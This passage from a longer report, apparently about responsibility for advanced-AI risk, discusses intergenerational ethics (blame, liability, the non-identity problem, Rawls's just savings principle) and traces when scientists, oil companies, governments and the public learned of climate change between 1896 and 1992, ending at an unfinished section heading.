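# Which generation is responsible for the risks of advanced AI, and since when

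## What it means to hold a generation responsible

Generational responsibility for a danger is the question of which generation has the task of dealing with it, and who should answer for it if that generation fails. Philosophers treat it as part of intergenerational justice, the study of what people owe to earlier and later generations. The question matters most for dangers that take longer than one working life to understand or to arrive. Climate change made it a practical dispute, and people now raise it about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A few scientists described the dangers of advanced AI in the middle of the twentieth century, but many others doubted them until recently.

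In a hypothetical case, an engineer warns in the 1950s that a type of nuclear waste tank may leak. By the 1990s most experts agree. In the 2040s one of the tanks leaks, and people die. Whose job was it to prevent this? The adults of the 1950s had the most time but the least reason to believe the warning. Those of the 1990s had good reason to believe it and perhaps still enough time. Those of the 2040s know the danger is real, but the window of action, the period in which people can still prevent a danger without excessive sacrifice, has closed. Arguments about responsibility often rely on a knowledge date, the date from which someone knew of the danger or could have known. Such arguments must first specify who that someone is and what sort of responsibility is in question.

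### Cohorts, age groups and the unborn

People use the word "generation" in several senses. Often they mean a birth cohort, which is everyone born in a given span of years, such as 1946 to 1964. A cohort keeps the same members as they age, so this one was between 25 and 44 in 1990 and is between 61 and 80 in 2026. Sometimes they mean an age group, such as people in their forties, whose members change over time. Nobody who was in their forties in 1990 is still in their forties in 2026. They can also mean everyone alive now, as opposed to people not yet born.

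Public argument often mixes fairness between young and old with fairness between living and future people. In Prospect's *Can philosophy help us through the generation wars?* (2023), the philosopher Sasha Mudd reports young people's complaint that the "boomer cohort" broke its side of a bargain, and treats both kinds of fairness as parts of one subject. They need different arguments. A pension rule that favours the old can be fair if everyone lives under it both when young and when old. That reasoning does not apply to a cohort that leaves a danger behind when it dies, because its members will not be alive to face it.

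The unborn are a harder case still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, distant generations cannot trade or cooperate with each other, and the living can ruin the prospects of people two centuries from now, who can do nothing to them in return. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, notes that the common idea of justice as reciprocity therefore seems not to apply between generations that do not overlap. Some philosophers even deny that future people have rights against the living because, they argue, a right-holder must be able to demand or waive what the right protects. Others tie rights to interests, and future people will have interests that present acts can damage. Ordinary judgement supports tying rights to interests. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines leaving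 broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The glass harms the child, and it is hard to see why the child's date of birth should matter.

Real generations overlap, so there is no single day on which one hands responsibility to the next. A woman born in 1940 could vote in response to a warning that scientists issued in 1990, and she may still vote in 2026 alongside grandchildren born after it. In the years between, people her age ran ministries and firms, then gradually stopped running them. Responsibility for a delay of forty years therefore falls on several cohorts at once, in shares that shift every year. The young cannot safely wait until they take office, since it may be too late to act by then, and the old keep their votes and savings after they retire. Each set of office-holders also has a motive to leave the danger to the next. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner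 calls this pattern the "tyranny of the contemporary", in which every generation takes modest benefits for itself while the burdens accumulate for its successors.

### Blame, payment and prevention

"Responsible", like "generation", has several meanings. A person may deserve blame for a danger, owe money because of it, or have the task of stopping it. Blame is a backward-looking form of responsibility, for what someone has already done or failed to do. Prevention is forward-looking, and the task can fall to people who did not cause the danger, as when firefighters put out a fire they did not light. Liability to pay falls between the two, because payment for past damage may be required from the people who caused it or from people simply because they can afford it.

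Philosophers commonly hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if they helped cause it, knew or could have known of it, and could have acted otherwise. In *Group Responsibility*, Christian List (2019) includes versions of the last two among the conditions for being fit to bear responsibility at all, along with the ability to make moral judgements and follow them. Hammers do not meet these conditions, and neither do animals that pursue goals without any grasp of right and wrong.

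For List, the knowledge condition requires only that the agent have reasonable access to the relevant information. In an example of Parfit's, someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger. If the archer should have known that someone might be in the wood, he is guilty of gross negligence, even though he could not see or name his victim. Lawyers treat people as knowing what they should have known, and call this constructive knowledge. Ignorance excuses someone who could not reasonably have been expected to know, but not someone who failed to inquire or ignored the evidence.

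To be responsible, the archer in that example only has to believe that someone might be standing among the trees, not that it is certain or even likely. By the same reasoning, people who hear a serious warning cannot excuse themselves merely by pointing out that the experts had not yet agreed. They can fairly say that the warning had little support. Nobody can act on every warning, and much of the argument about past generations is about how well supported a given warning was at the time.

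Blame depends on the effects people could have predicted when they acted. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a drunken driver who injures you so badly that you lose a leg. A year later war breaks out, and the missing leg keeps you from a call-up that would have killed you. The driver saved your life but is still to blame, because he could not have predicted that. By the same reasoning, people who did great harm by an act that looked harmless to any careful observer are not to blame for it. Distance in time, however, is no defence. Economists often give future effects less weight for each year of delay, but Parfit calculates that at five per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He concludes that the practice is indefensible. Remote events may be harder to predict, and that can matter, but the excuse is then ignorance,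 not the delay itself.

Liability to pay requires less than blame does. Corvino (2025), in *The burden-sharing implications of the fixed-identity argument in climate ethics*, distinguishes three usual grounds for it. Under the polluter pays principle, those who caused a harm bear its cost in proportion to their contribution. Under the beneficiary pays principle, those who gained from the harmful activity bear the cost, even if they did not cause the harm. Under the ability to pay principle, those best able to bear the cost do so. Different parties can therefore be liable under each principle. For example, a country whose economy depends on banking may have grown rich from other countries' emissions while emitting little itself, so it could owe more as a beneficiary than as a polluter.

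Only the polluter pays principle requires a party to have helped cause the harm, and whether the party must also have known about the harm is disputed. Strict liability would make polluters pay even for harm that nobody could foresee, while its opponents argue that such ignorance is an excuse. This is the dispute over emissions made before about 1990. The beneficiary pays principle requires only that a party gained, whether or not it knew of the harm, and the ability to pay principle requires only that it has the money.

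A generation can have a duty to prevent a risk even if it did not help cause the risk or know about it in the past. It must have some control over the risk, since nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do, and it must know about the risk now or be able to find out. A generation that did nothing wrong may therefore still have this duty.

### Whether a generation can owe anything

All this supposes an agent who can know things and make choices, and a birth cohort is not obviously one. List counts something as an agent only if it has beliefs and goals and can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. A company may meet this test, but pedestrians whose chance movements end in a stampede do not. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating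 company had very bad safety standards, yet the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. If only individuals can bear responsibility, some of the responsibility for the disaster seems to belong to no one. List argues that a company can bear it because it has procedures for forming judgements and acting on them. A cohort has no meetings, officers or way of reaching a decision, so by that standard it looks much more like the pedestrians than the company.

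One common answer is that each member of a generation is responsible only for their own votes, work and purchases, and "the generation" is just a way of adding these up. This view doesn't require a collective being separate from its members. It also meets an old worry, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, that blaming a group for harms that only a few members directly caused erodes individual responsibility. But these individual shares may add up to too little. A minister who shelved a report, the owner of a tank factory and a hospital cleaner may all have been born in 1950, a year none of them chose. The cleaner's share of responsibility is close to nothing, and each ordinary voter's is not much larger.

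Another answer puts the duty on institutions. States, firms and universities can gather information, deliberate and act, and they outlive the people in them. A ministry that ignored a warning in 1990 is the same ministry in 2026, even if almost all its staff have changed, so responsibility can pass from one cohort to the next without children inheriting their parents' guilt. Institutions also have far more control than individuals. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite the United States federal government's 2022 budget of roughly six trillion dollars, its power to make law, and the influence of today's institutions on later ones. They argue that the case for giving real weight to the distant future may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

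Holding institutions responsible has drawbacks. When a state pays for an old failure, the money comes from current taxpayers, including those who arrived last year. Existing institutions may favour the present because future people have no vote. There may also be no institution with the authority to act on a new kind of danger.

Where no such body exists, one can say that people have a duty to organise. Suppose a swimmer is drowning and no single person on the beach can reach her, but ten of them could by forming a chain. Like the pedestrians, the ten strangers are not an agent, but each can see what needs to be done and can shout to the others, take a hand, or refuse. They have a duty to become a group that can carry out the rescue. They may fail to start because everyone is waiting for someone else to begin, and in a whole country that wait can last for decades.

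These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of responsibility. Blame belongs with the particular people and institutions that had both the knowledge and the control. The duty to organise concerns prevention, and it extends to people who have done nothing wrong. Saying that a generation failed is then shorthand for saying that many of its members, and the institutions they ran, could have known and acted, but neither acted nor built anything that would.

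### Rawls and the fair share of each generation

The best-known answer to how much each generation should do for the next is the just savings principle, which the American philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1971. He imagined people choosing a rule for saving without knowing which generation they belong to, or whether their society is rich or poor. In the later version of his argument, they must choose the rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. The philosopher Henry Shue described this in a 2019 piece for the Carnegie Council as a kind of "intergenerational Golden Rule".

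In a hypothetical poor country, people produce 100 units of goods a year, live on 95 and put 5 into schools, roads and courts. Because of that investment, their children produce 200 and save 30. The grandchildren produce 400, and by then just institutions are secure, so they need only replace what wears out. These figures are only illustrative, since Rawls never fixed any rates, as Picchio (2024) explains in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*. In Rawls's account, the share saved rises as saving becomes easier, until a stage at which justice requires no further growth. If the children wonder whether they may save nothing, they can consider what would have happened if their parents had followed the same rule. They would still be producing 100, which they would hardly want.

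Rawls was writing about economic saving, but his principle can be extended to dangers. Even a generation that no longer needs to add to what it inherited must hand on its just institutions in working order, and it fails to do so if it also hands on something that may destroy them.

Rawls's just savings principle is less help with the waste tanks. Critics object that the first generation saves and receives nothing in return. Picchio defends Rawls, but only by supposing that the people who choose the rule aim for the best possible outcome, whereas Rawls usually has them guard against the worst. Those who first learn of a danger are in a similar position to that first generation, since they must take on the work of prevention though nobody before them did any. A more serious problem is that the principle assumes every generation does its part. Rawls left earlier failures to save to a separate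 branch of his theory, on injustice and non-compliance, and disputes over when a danger became known are nearly always about such failures. The principle gives each generation a share but has no rule for dividing up a share that an earlier generation left undone, so it can't settle what people in the 2020s owe if those of the 1990s did too little.

### Victims who owe their existence to the danger

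Parfit found a stranger difficulty, which he illustrated with two cases that look alike. In the first, a technician is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks radiation that kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born if the technician had checked the tank, so his laziness is plainly worse for them. In the second, a community chooses between two energy policies. It picks the one that makes life somewhat more comfortable for two hundred years but carries a risk of catastrophe after that. The catastrophe happens, and it is as bad as the one in the first case.

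An energy policy, however, changes jobs, journeys and incomes. People meet different partners under it, or have children with the same partner at different times, and a child conceived months later grows from different cells and is a different child. Even a small disruption can have this effect. Parfit remarks that the British miners' strike of 1974, which closed television down an hour early, affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two centuries, he supposes, no one alive under one policy would have been born under the other. The victims of the risky policy, whose lives are on the whole worth living, therefore cannot say that the safe policy would have been better for them, because under it they would never have lived. If an act can be wrong only by being worse for someone, the community did no wrong. The non-identity problem is that a policy which changes who is born seems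 to harm none of the people born because of it.

Parfit was inclined to think the objection to the community was exactly as strong as the objection to the technician. He tested this on two medical programmes, one that treats women during pregnancy and one that advises women to wait two months before conceiving. Under either programme, 1,000 fewer children a year would be born with the same handicap. Only treatment during pregnancy makes any particular child better off, but Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile.

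Others accept the odd conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, David Boonin holds that such choices are not wrong when the resulting lives are worth living, and that people think otherwise because low well-being usually means that someone made the sufferer worse off. Most philosophers resist this view. It would excuse almost any reckless policy large enough to alter when people have children.

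A more popular reply is to compare whole outcomes instead of looking for a victim. Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse when those who live are worse off than the others would have been. This handles the two energy policies if both lead to the same number of people. If the numbers differ, we need a broader rule, and the obvious candidate is to add up everyone's well-being. But then a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living could count as better than a smaller one whose members live very well, a result Parfit called repugnant.

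Another option is to maintain that there are victims but redefine harm. On the threshold view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends, one can harm people by causing them to live below a decent standard, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers disagree about where the standard lies. The view also misses some harms. A thief who steals a very rich man's car leaves him far above any such standard, and the encyclopedia considers keeping the ordinary comparison alongside the threshold for such cases. These problems are fairly minor for catastrophes, because people who die of radiation sickness fall below any standard that anyone has proposed. Extinction is different because people who never exist have no rights to violate, so the objection to it has to rest on the living people who would die or on something other than rights.

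The problem weakens when the danger is near. Corvino examines an argument that Lukas Tank made about climate change in 2022. A girl who is five years old in 2026 will be 35 in 2056. No policy adopted today can change who she is. If people choose a risky course now and the harm comes in 2056, she will be worse off, in the ordinary sense, than she would have been. The case for preventing a danger that may strike within a few decades does not require a theory about possible people.

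Corvino shows that the argument does not cover acts from before the girl's conception. Those acts may be among the conditions of her existence, and so, if harm must make someone worse off, they did not harm her. He counts emissions from before 1980 as historical, and more than 70 per cent of the people now alive began life after that. Anyone who relies on fixed identities alone has a reason to cut emissions today, but needs another ground, such as ability to pay, for deciding who bears the cost of past emissions. The philosopher George Sher offers a partial solution, which is that failing to repair an earlier wrong can be a new wrong against people alive at the time of the failure. The engineers who buried a bad tank before the girl was born may not have harmed her then, but people who knowingly leave it in the ground after her birth do harm her, and because generations overlap, they are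 sometimes the same engineers.

### Four stages of public knowledge

Dividing "people knew" into stages makes it easier to compare one danger with another. The four stages below were devised for this report and do not come from any court or philosopher.

1. Someone states a possibility. An engineer writes that tanks of this design might leak.
2. Someone explains a mechanism. A chemist shows how the waste eats through steel, and how long it takes.
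3. Someone observes evidence. Inspectors find radiation in the soil beside a tank.
4. An official or expert consensus forms. The regulator, or a body that represents the field, accepts that the danger is real.

The knowledge date falls at different stages for different people, because what they should have known depends on their position. The firm that builds the tanks ought to investigate at the first stage and has very little excuse after the second. A minister with scientific advisers should probably be asking questions by the third. A shopkeeper may reasonably hear nothing until the fourth. A danger is publicly knowable once it is established and accessible enough that a reasonable person outside the specialist field could have learned of it. In most cases that happens between the third and fourth stages, or later if the inspectors' findings are kept secret. If they are, the firm knows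 of the danger while the public is excusably ignorant, and a sentence such as "they knew in 1975" is true of only a few hundred people in that generation.

The stages can also occur out of order. Doctors may see the illness before anyone can explain it, and experts may agree on a danger from theory alone. Some dangers give no small signs first, as when a tank explodes without ever having leaked. People who insist on observed evidence before acting on such a danger may get it only when it is too late to act.

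## How climate change became known, 1896 to 1992

Climate change went through all four stages in just under a century, but scientists, fossil fuel companies, governments and the public reached them at different times.

In 1859 the Irish physicist John Tyndall demonstrated that carbon dioxide, the gas released by burning coal and oil, traps heat, according to elDiarioAR's *Los países que más contaminan conocían los riesgos climáticos décadas antes*. Scientists took much longer to learn how strong the effect is, whether the gas was building up in the air, and whether warming would do harm.

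### A calculation without a warning

In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the first numerical estimate of how carbon dioxide affects the Earth's temperature. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature of the Ground*, he calculated how temperatures would change if the gas rose or fell, and found that doubling it would cause about 5°C of warming. His estimate was not far from the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, gave in 2001, according to History of Information.

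The year 1896 is a poor date for when climate change became known, although the climate history site All Our Yesterdays calls Arrhenius's paper from that year the touchstone for articles about how long people have known. The paper supplied a mechanism, the second stage, before anyone had described a danger. Arrhenius wrote it for other scientists, mainly to explain the ice ages. When he later wrote about industrial emissions, he expected the warming to be slow and to make cold countries more pleasant. Most of his field rejected the mechanism, many of them because they believed that water vapour already blocked the same heat and that the oceans would absorb nearly all the extra gas.

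In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar presented evidence that the world had already warmed, and he thought the warming welcome. Research in the 1950s answered the main scientific objections to the idea that carbon dioxide emissions would warm the climate. In 1957 the American scientists Roger Revelle and Hans Suess found that the oceans absorb carbon dioxide more slowly than people had assumed. According to Inside Climate News' *Governments Knew the Risks of Global Warming as They Chose Fossil-Fueled Growth*, Revelle and Suess described the burning of fossil fuels as a "large-scale geophysical experiment".

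The next year Charles David Keeling began regular measurements on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. He found about 315 parts of carbon dioxide per million parts of air, and within a few years his measurements showed that the figure was rising. It passed 430 in 2026. Keeling's readings belong to the third stage, observed evidence, but they showed only that the cause of warming was growing. Scientists did not agree until the 1990s that they had detected the climate's response. Much of the disagreement about dates arises because some people ask for evidence of rising carbon dioxide and others ask for evidence that the climate had responded.

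### The White House report of 1965

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson released *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. A group under Revelle wrote the report's 23-page appendix on carbon dioxide. They expected fossil fuels to raise the amount of the gas in the air by 14 to 30 per cent by 2000, and the actual rise was 15.5 per cent, according to RenewEconomy's *A 50th anniversary few remember* (2015).

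The committee's scientists wrote only that the rise "may be" enough to produce measurable and perhaps marked changes in the climate people live in, and that these could be harmful to human beings. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* quotes them as writing that the emissions would "almost certainly cause significant changes", but in the original sentence those words apply to the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The scientists wanted to explore ways to offset the warming, such as scattering reflective particles over the sea, and did not propose burning less fuel.

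Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* records that President Johnson thought the report of enough general interest to send it to the public as well as to officials. Anyone could buy a copy for $1.25. By 1965, scientists had a sound mechanism for warming and good measurements of carbon dioxide. An official body had accepted that the danger deserved study, but none had yet concluded that serious harm was coming.

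### How the experts came to agree

Twelve years later, the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations* still said that reliable estimates of the climatic changes "could very well require decades". In 1979 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences to look again, and the academy brought together nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney. They compared the computer models of two independent teams and searched for any overlooked process that might make the warming negligible, but found none. They estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C, and saw "no reason to doubt that climate changes will result". They also warned that the oceans would delay the warming, perhaps until a large change was already unavoidable.

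The Charney report was the fourth stage, an expert consensus based on theory before anyone had clearly observed the warming. It was written for American officials. The first World Climate Conference, held in Geneva in February of the same year, had a wider audience and made a weaker claim. Scientists from about 50 countries called it "plausible" that carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and appealed to all governments to foresee and prevent harmful changes. The American Institute of Physics's history of climate science also includes a section on a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, where scientists concluded that warming over the next half-century could exceed any in human history.

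In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee he was 99 per cent certain that the world was warming and that chance variation was not the reason. Newspapers put his testimony on their front pages. Many of his colleagues accepted the physics but thought it too early to claim that the warming had been detected.

The IPCC sided with the cautious in its first report, published in 1990. Its scientists were certain that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, and they predicted about 0.3°C of warming per decade if nothing changed. But they wrote that natural variation could still account for the warming so far, and that unequivocal detection was probably a decade or more away. The report differed from earlier United Nations assessments mainly in its political standing. States had no say in who took part in those assessments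 or what they concluded, according to a review of climate governance from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Governments had set up the IPCC themselves, so they could not easily dismiss its findings as someone else's opinion. In 1992 more than 150 states signed the United Nations climate convention in Rio de Janeiro, after which none of them could claim to be unaware of the problem. They promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate and agreed that a lack of full certainty was no reason to postpone action.

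### What the fossil fuel companies knew

Oil companies heard about the problem early. John (2024), in *Revealed*, describes how an oil-funded body that dealt with smog in Los Angeles paid for some of Keeling's first measurements, before he went to Hawaii. In a 1954 proposal, the researchers told this body that changes in carbon dioxide might matter to "civilization". The Prindle Institute's *Climate Change and the Defense of Ignorance* dates awareness at Humble Oil, now part of ExxonMobil, to 1957, and at the industry's American trade association to 1958. In 1968 the researchers Elmer Robinson and Bob Robbins warned the association in a study it had commissioned. Mother Jones' *What Big Oil Knew About Its Products' Climate Risks* points out that the science was already being discussed publicly by then. Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta, in *Early warnings and emerging accountability*, followed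 the French oil company Total from 1971, when a company publication carried an article describing the rise in carbon dioxide as very worrying.

Dates like these are the earliest found so far. In 2023, historians still dated Shell's awareness to the 1980s at the latest. DeSmog's *The Lovelock Papers* (2026) then published the full text of a climate report that the British scientist James Lovelock wrote for Shell in June 1966 and that the company never made public. One consultant's report gave the directors reason to ask whether he was right, but it does not prove that they believed him. In its response for DeSmog's *Lost Decade*, Shell said that it had no unique knowledge and that scientists, governments and the media debated the matter openly.

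Exxon is the best-documented case, and the only one in which anyone has measured how good a company's knowledge was. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) covers 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 global temperature forecasts, along with the greenhouse gas levels they were based on. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

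The comparison with what actually happened ran to 2019 and took two forms. One simply set the predicted warming per decade against the observed warming. That can be unfair to a forecaster who understood the climate but misjudged how much fuel the world would burn, so the other comparison corrected for it. It divided the warming by the change in forcing (the extra heat that the gases trap, in watts per square metre) and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds 3.7 watts:

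implied warming for a doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

For example, if a model projects 0.2°C of warming while forcing rises by 0.37 watts per square metre, it implies 2°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. A forecast passed if its difference from the observations was within the 95 per cent margin of error.

Ten of the 16 forecasts passed on warming per decade, and 12 passed after the correction for forcing. Some documents gave high and low scenarios in the same graph. If each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 passed on warming per decade and 9 passed after the correction. These four counts give the published accuracy range of 63 to 83 per cent. The average forecast was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in independent research. Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect match and zero is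 no better than predicting no warming. The average was 67 per cent for all the forecasts and 72 to 75 per cent for the company's own models. The earliest forecast, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored minus 49 per cent after the correction for forcing.

The scores measure how accurate the forecasts were, not how confident Exxon could justifiably have been at the time. A manager who read a "proprietary" briefing in 1982 could not know how well its graph would match the temperatures of 2019. Five of the twelve documents were published papers, including the 1985 paper with the best single result, 99 per cent on warming per decade. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, though anyone can repeat their arithmetic. The results show that from about 1980 Exxon knew roughly as much as university and government scientists did, which is enough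 to defeat a plea of ignorance from then on.

### What governments knew

Historians have paid far less attention to governments. In July 2026 the Center for International Environmental Law, a legal campaign group, published *Early Warnings*, a study of the United States, the Soviet Union and several other industrial states. It uses government archives, official memoranda, scientific papers and press reports to test what some of these states had told the International Court of Justice. The United States had told the court that "general awareness" of the risk came only in the late 1980s, and Germany had pointed to the IPCC reports of the 1990s.

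The strongest evidence of early knowledge comes from the United States. *Major emitters knew of fossil fuel dangers decades earlier than claimed* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the US Air Force published a compendium in 1951 that discussed carbon dioxide and climate, and that Revelle briefed a congressional committee in 1956 and 1957. In 1963, participants at a conference of the Conservation Foundation, a private body, estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause about 4°C of warming. They warned that the polar ice could melt and that "many life forms would be annihilated". The proceedings went to university and government libraries across the country.

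Elsewhere, the researchers found a 1968 symposium in France where officials and industry discussed alternatives to fossil fuels, and Canadian staff newsletters from the 1970s in which government scientists wrote openly about climate change. Rzeczpospolita's *Emisje i zmiany klimatu* also mentions a 1958 book on human influence on the weather by the Soviet geophysicist E. K. Fyodorov. By 1979, one study had estimated that swift action could hold carbon dioxide at around 403 parts per million, a level the world has since exceeded.

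Lindsay Fenlock, the lead author, told Inside Climate News that the study was not meant to be comprehensive, and it assigns no legal liability to any country. It comes from an organisation that wants states to pay, and its researchers were looking for early warnings. A paper in a ministry library does not prove that a minister read it. There is also less evidence about governments outside the United States. The German government scientist Hermann Flohn published a paper on climate change in 1941, but according to elDiarioAR the subject reached West German political institutions in the 1970s.

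States employ scientists to advise them, so a state had constructive knowledge of climate change once the warning had reached people whose job was to pass it on. By that standard, the evidence that the United States had this knowledge is reasonable from 1957 and good from 1965. For most other states, it is good only from the 1970s.

### Reading old warnings with hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it was. Anyone who searches archives for early warnings of climate change is prone to it. In 1912 a New Zealand newspaper printed a few lines about coal smoke warming the earth, which people now share as proof of how long everyone has known. The item also said that the effect might be considerable "in a few centuries", so few of its readers can have thought it urgent.

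To judge fairly how officials in 1965 responded to warnings that proved right, one would also have to read the warnings that proved wrong and ask whether anyone could have told them apart at the time. The appendix on carbon dioxide took up 23 pages of a report of more than 300, which also covered sewage, farm waste and polluted soil and gave no sign that these mattered less. Harvard Gazette's *Did lawmakers know role of fossil fuels in climate change* (2024) describes a paper on the period by the historian Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who found that experts then saw carbon dioxide as one of many environmental threats. The paper itself has a section on weather modification research, which studied deliberate and accidental changes to the weather together. In the 1970s, some readers were also unsure whether the climate would warm or cool. Irish Examiner's *Sixty years of climate change warnings*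 describes a study by Central Intelligence Agency analysts, who had heard from scientists who expected cooling and from others who expected warming.

People can also date the knowledge too late because they have forgotten the early work. Oreskes told the Harvard Gazette that her team had found "a universe of scientific work that got lost, forgotten, or buried". One warning among 200 is easy to miss, but well-placed scientists repeated this one in 1957, 1963, 1965 and 1979, each time with better evidence. Most false alarms do not follow that pattern. Nobody had yet given the adults of 1965 grounds to give up oil, so the fair question is whether they looked into the matter, and to some extent they did. The harder questions are about what governments and companies did with what they had learned by 1979.

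### Four dates that people can defend

Knowledge of climate change can be dated to 1965 because the government of the largest emitter then had a written warning, based on a sound mechanism, from experts it had chosen. That date is fair for that government and for companies that employed scientists, but too early for the public. If knowledge requires an expert finding that serious harm is likely, 1965 is too early for anyone.

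By 1979 experts had made that finding. They agreed on the size of the warming and had looked hard for a reason to doubt it, and the Geneva conference had put the issue before every government. 1979 is probably the best date for governments in general and for the large oil companies, although the evidence still came from models and most citizens had never heard of the Charney report.

Those who choose 1988 are thinking of the ordinary voter. The public had been told about climate change before then, even on television. Savage Minds' *Climate Warnings Were Clear for Decades* (2026) describes an educational film from the late 1950s by the Hollywood director Frank Capra, explaining that factories and cars might be changing the climate. But a viewer could not tell whether the claim was well supported. After Hansen's 1988 testimony, a newspaper reader could hardly miss the issue, even if the expert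 most in the news was more confident than his field.

In 1990 climate scientists gave a collective assessment through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a body that governments had created. This is the easiest date to defend because almost nobody can dispute that states knew by then. But it is a late date, since it marks when denial became untenable, and a careful government could have known earlier. How much moral weight the date can bear is a separate dispute.

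### Organised doubt

As the public learned more about climate change after 1988, it also faced an industry drive to "emphasize the uncertainty". *Climate Fraud 101* (Carpenter and Allen, 2026), a collection of 101 industry documents from a group that campaigns against the oil companies, dates this drive to the years 1988 to 1996. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group backed by fossil fuel companies, began work in 1989. Truthout's *Secretive fossil fuel lobby group manipulated UN climate programs* reports that the coalition's representatives regularly met IPCC scientists to press for wording that suited the industry, and in one case boasted that the panel had accepted their text "almost in its entirety".

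In a 1998 plan, the American Petroleum Institute defined victory as when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and these had become "conventional wisdom" (quoted in Center for International Environmental Law, *Oil Industry Knowledge of and Responses to Carbon Risk*, 2017). In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming, although his company's scientists had been publishing forecasts of that warming for fifteen years.

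Some of the uncertainty was real. In 1990 the IPCC wrote that the detection of human-caused warming was not yet certain, and a company could fairly repeat that. It no longer could after 1995, when the IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. That same year, the coalition's technical advisers told it that nobody could deny the basic science, and the coalition kept their conclusion private.

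Doubt of this kind can make the people it deceived responsible from a later date, because outsiders find it harder to learn of a danger when well-funded and respectable-looking organisations contradict the experts. But they could still have learned of this danger, because the IPCC's findings were in every serious newspaper, and a legislator with scientific staff had little excuse for believing an advertisement instead. The campaign also cannot explain ignorance in 1965 or 1979, because most of the campaign came later. Before then, companies mainly kept quiet, as Shell did with Lovelock's report.

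For the people who spread the doubt, that doubt does not delay the date from which they are responsible. They cannot use an uncertainty they were paying to exaggerate as an excuse, and an internal plan to change what citizens believe is evidence of what the planners knew. Someone who followed the subject only through television might fairly be held responsible only from the mid-1990s, but an executive who had read the forecasts in 1982 had known for sixteen years when he or she approved the advertisements in 1998.

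## The dispute over emissions made before 1990

Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about who should pay for emissions that people made before they had good reason to think them harmful. Most use 1990, the latest of the four dates, as the cutoff and ask how far ignorance excuses earlier emissions.

### The ignorance objection

Under the polluter pays principle, polluters should pay to cut future emissions, adapt to unavoidable warming, and compensate the people climate change harms. Some argue against charging them for emissions made before 1990.

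1. Polluters should pay only for harm that they could have foreseen.
2. Before about 1990, emitters could not reasonably have foreseen that their emissions would do serious harm.
3. Polluters therefore do not owe the cost of those emissions, and someone else must bear it.

The last clause also depends on the premise that the victims should not bear the cost themselves, which nearly everyone in the debate accepts.

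The first premise has some support in ordinary judgement. Kingston's *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions* gives the example of a walker who spits an orange pip off a mountain path and accidentally starts a rockslide. Nobody would hold the walker responsible for harm to the people below, because nothing suggested that the slope was unstable. Bowman's *Ignorance Isn't Bliss* (2015) finds two ideas behind the premise, that a person owes compensation only for harm they are morally responsible for and that reasonable ignorance removes moral responsibility. Critics can attack either idea or deny that the emitters' ignorance was reasonable.

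The 1990 date comes from the IPCC's first report. García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, reports that the philosopher Axel Gosseries, the political theorists Simon Caney and Derek Bell, and several others treat the objection as serious for emissions before that report. They reason that scientists had not reached a consensus until then, so governments and citizens could not be expected to know. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, notes that Gosseries considered 1840, 1896, 1967, 1990 and 1995, and Kingston calls any single date a crude approximation. The year was also convenient because the 1992 climate convention measured rich countries' progress against their 1990 emissions, though that was an accounting choice and does not establish who is to blame.

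One could try to avoid the problem by dividing the entire cost according to emissions since 1990, as the philosopher Peter Singer has suggested. Kingston replies that countries which industrialised recently would then pay for more damage than they caused. If recent emitters instead pay only for the damage from emissions since 1990, the victims, who are mostly poor people in the tropics, bear the rest of the cost.

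### How much each date excuses

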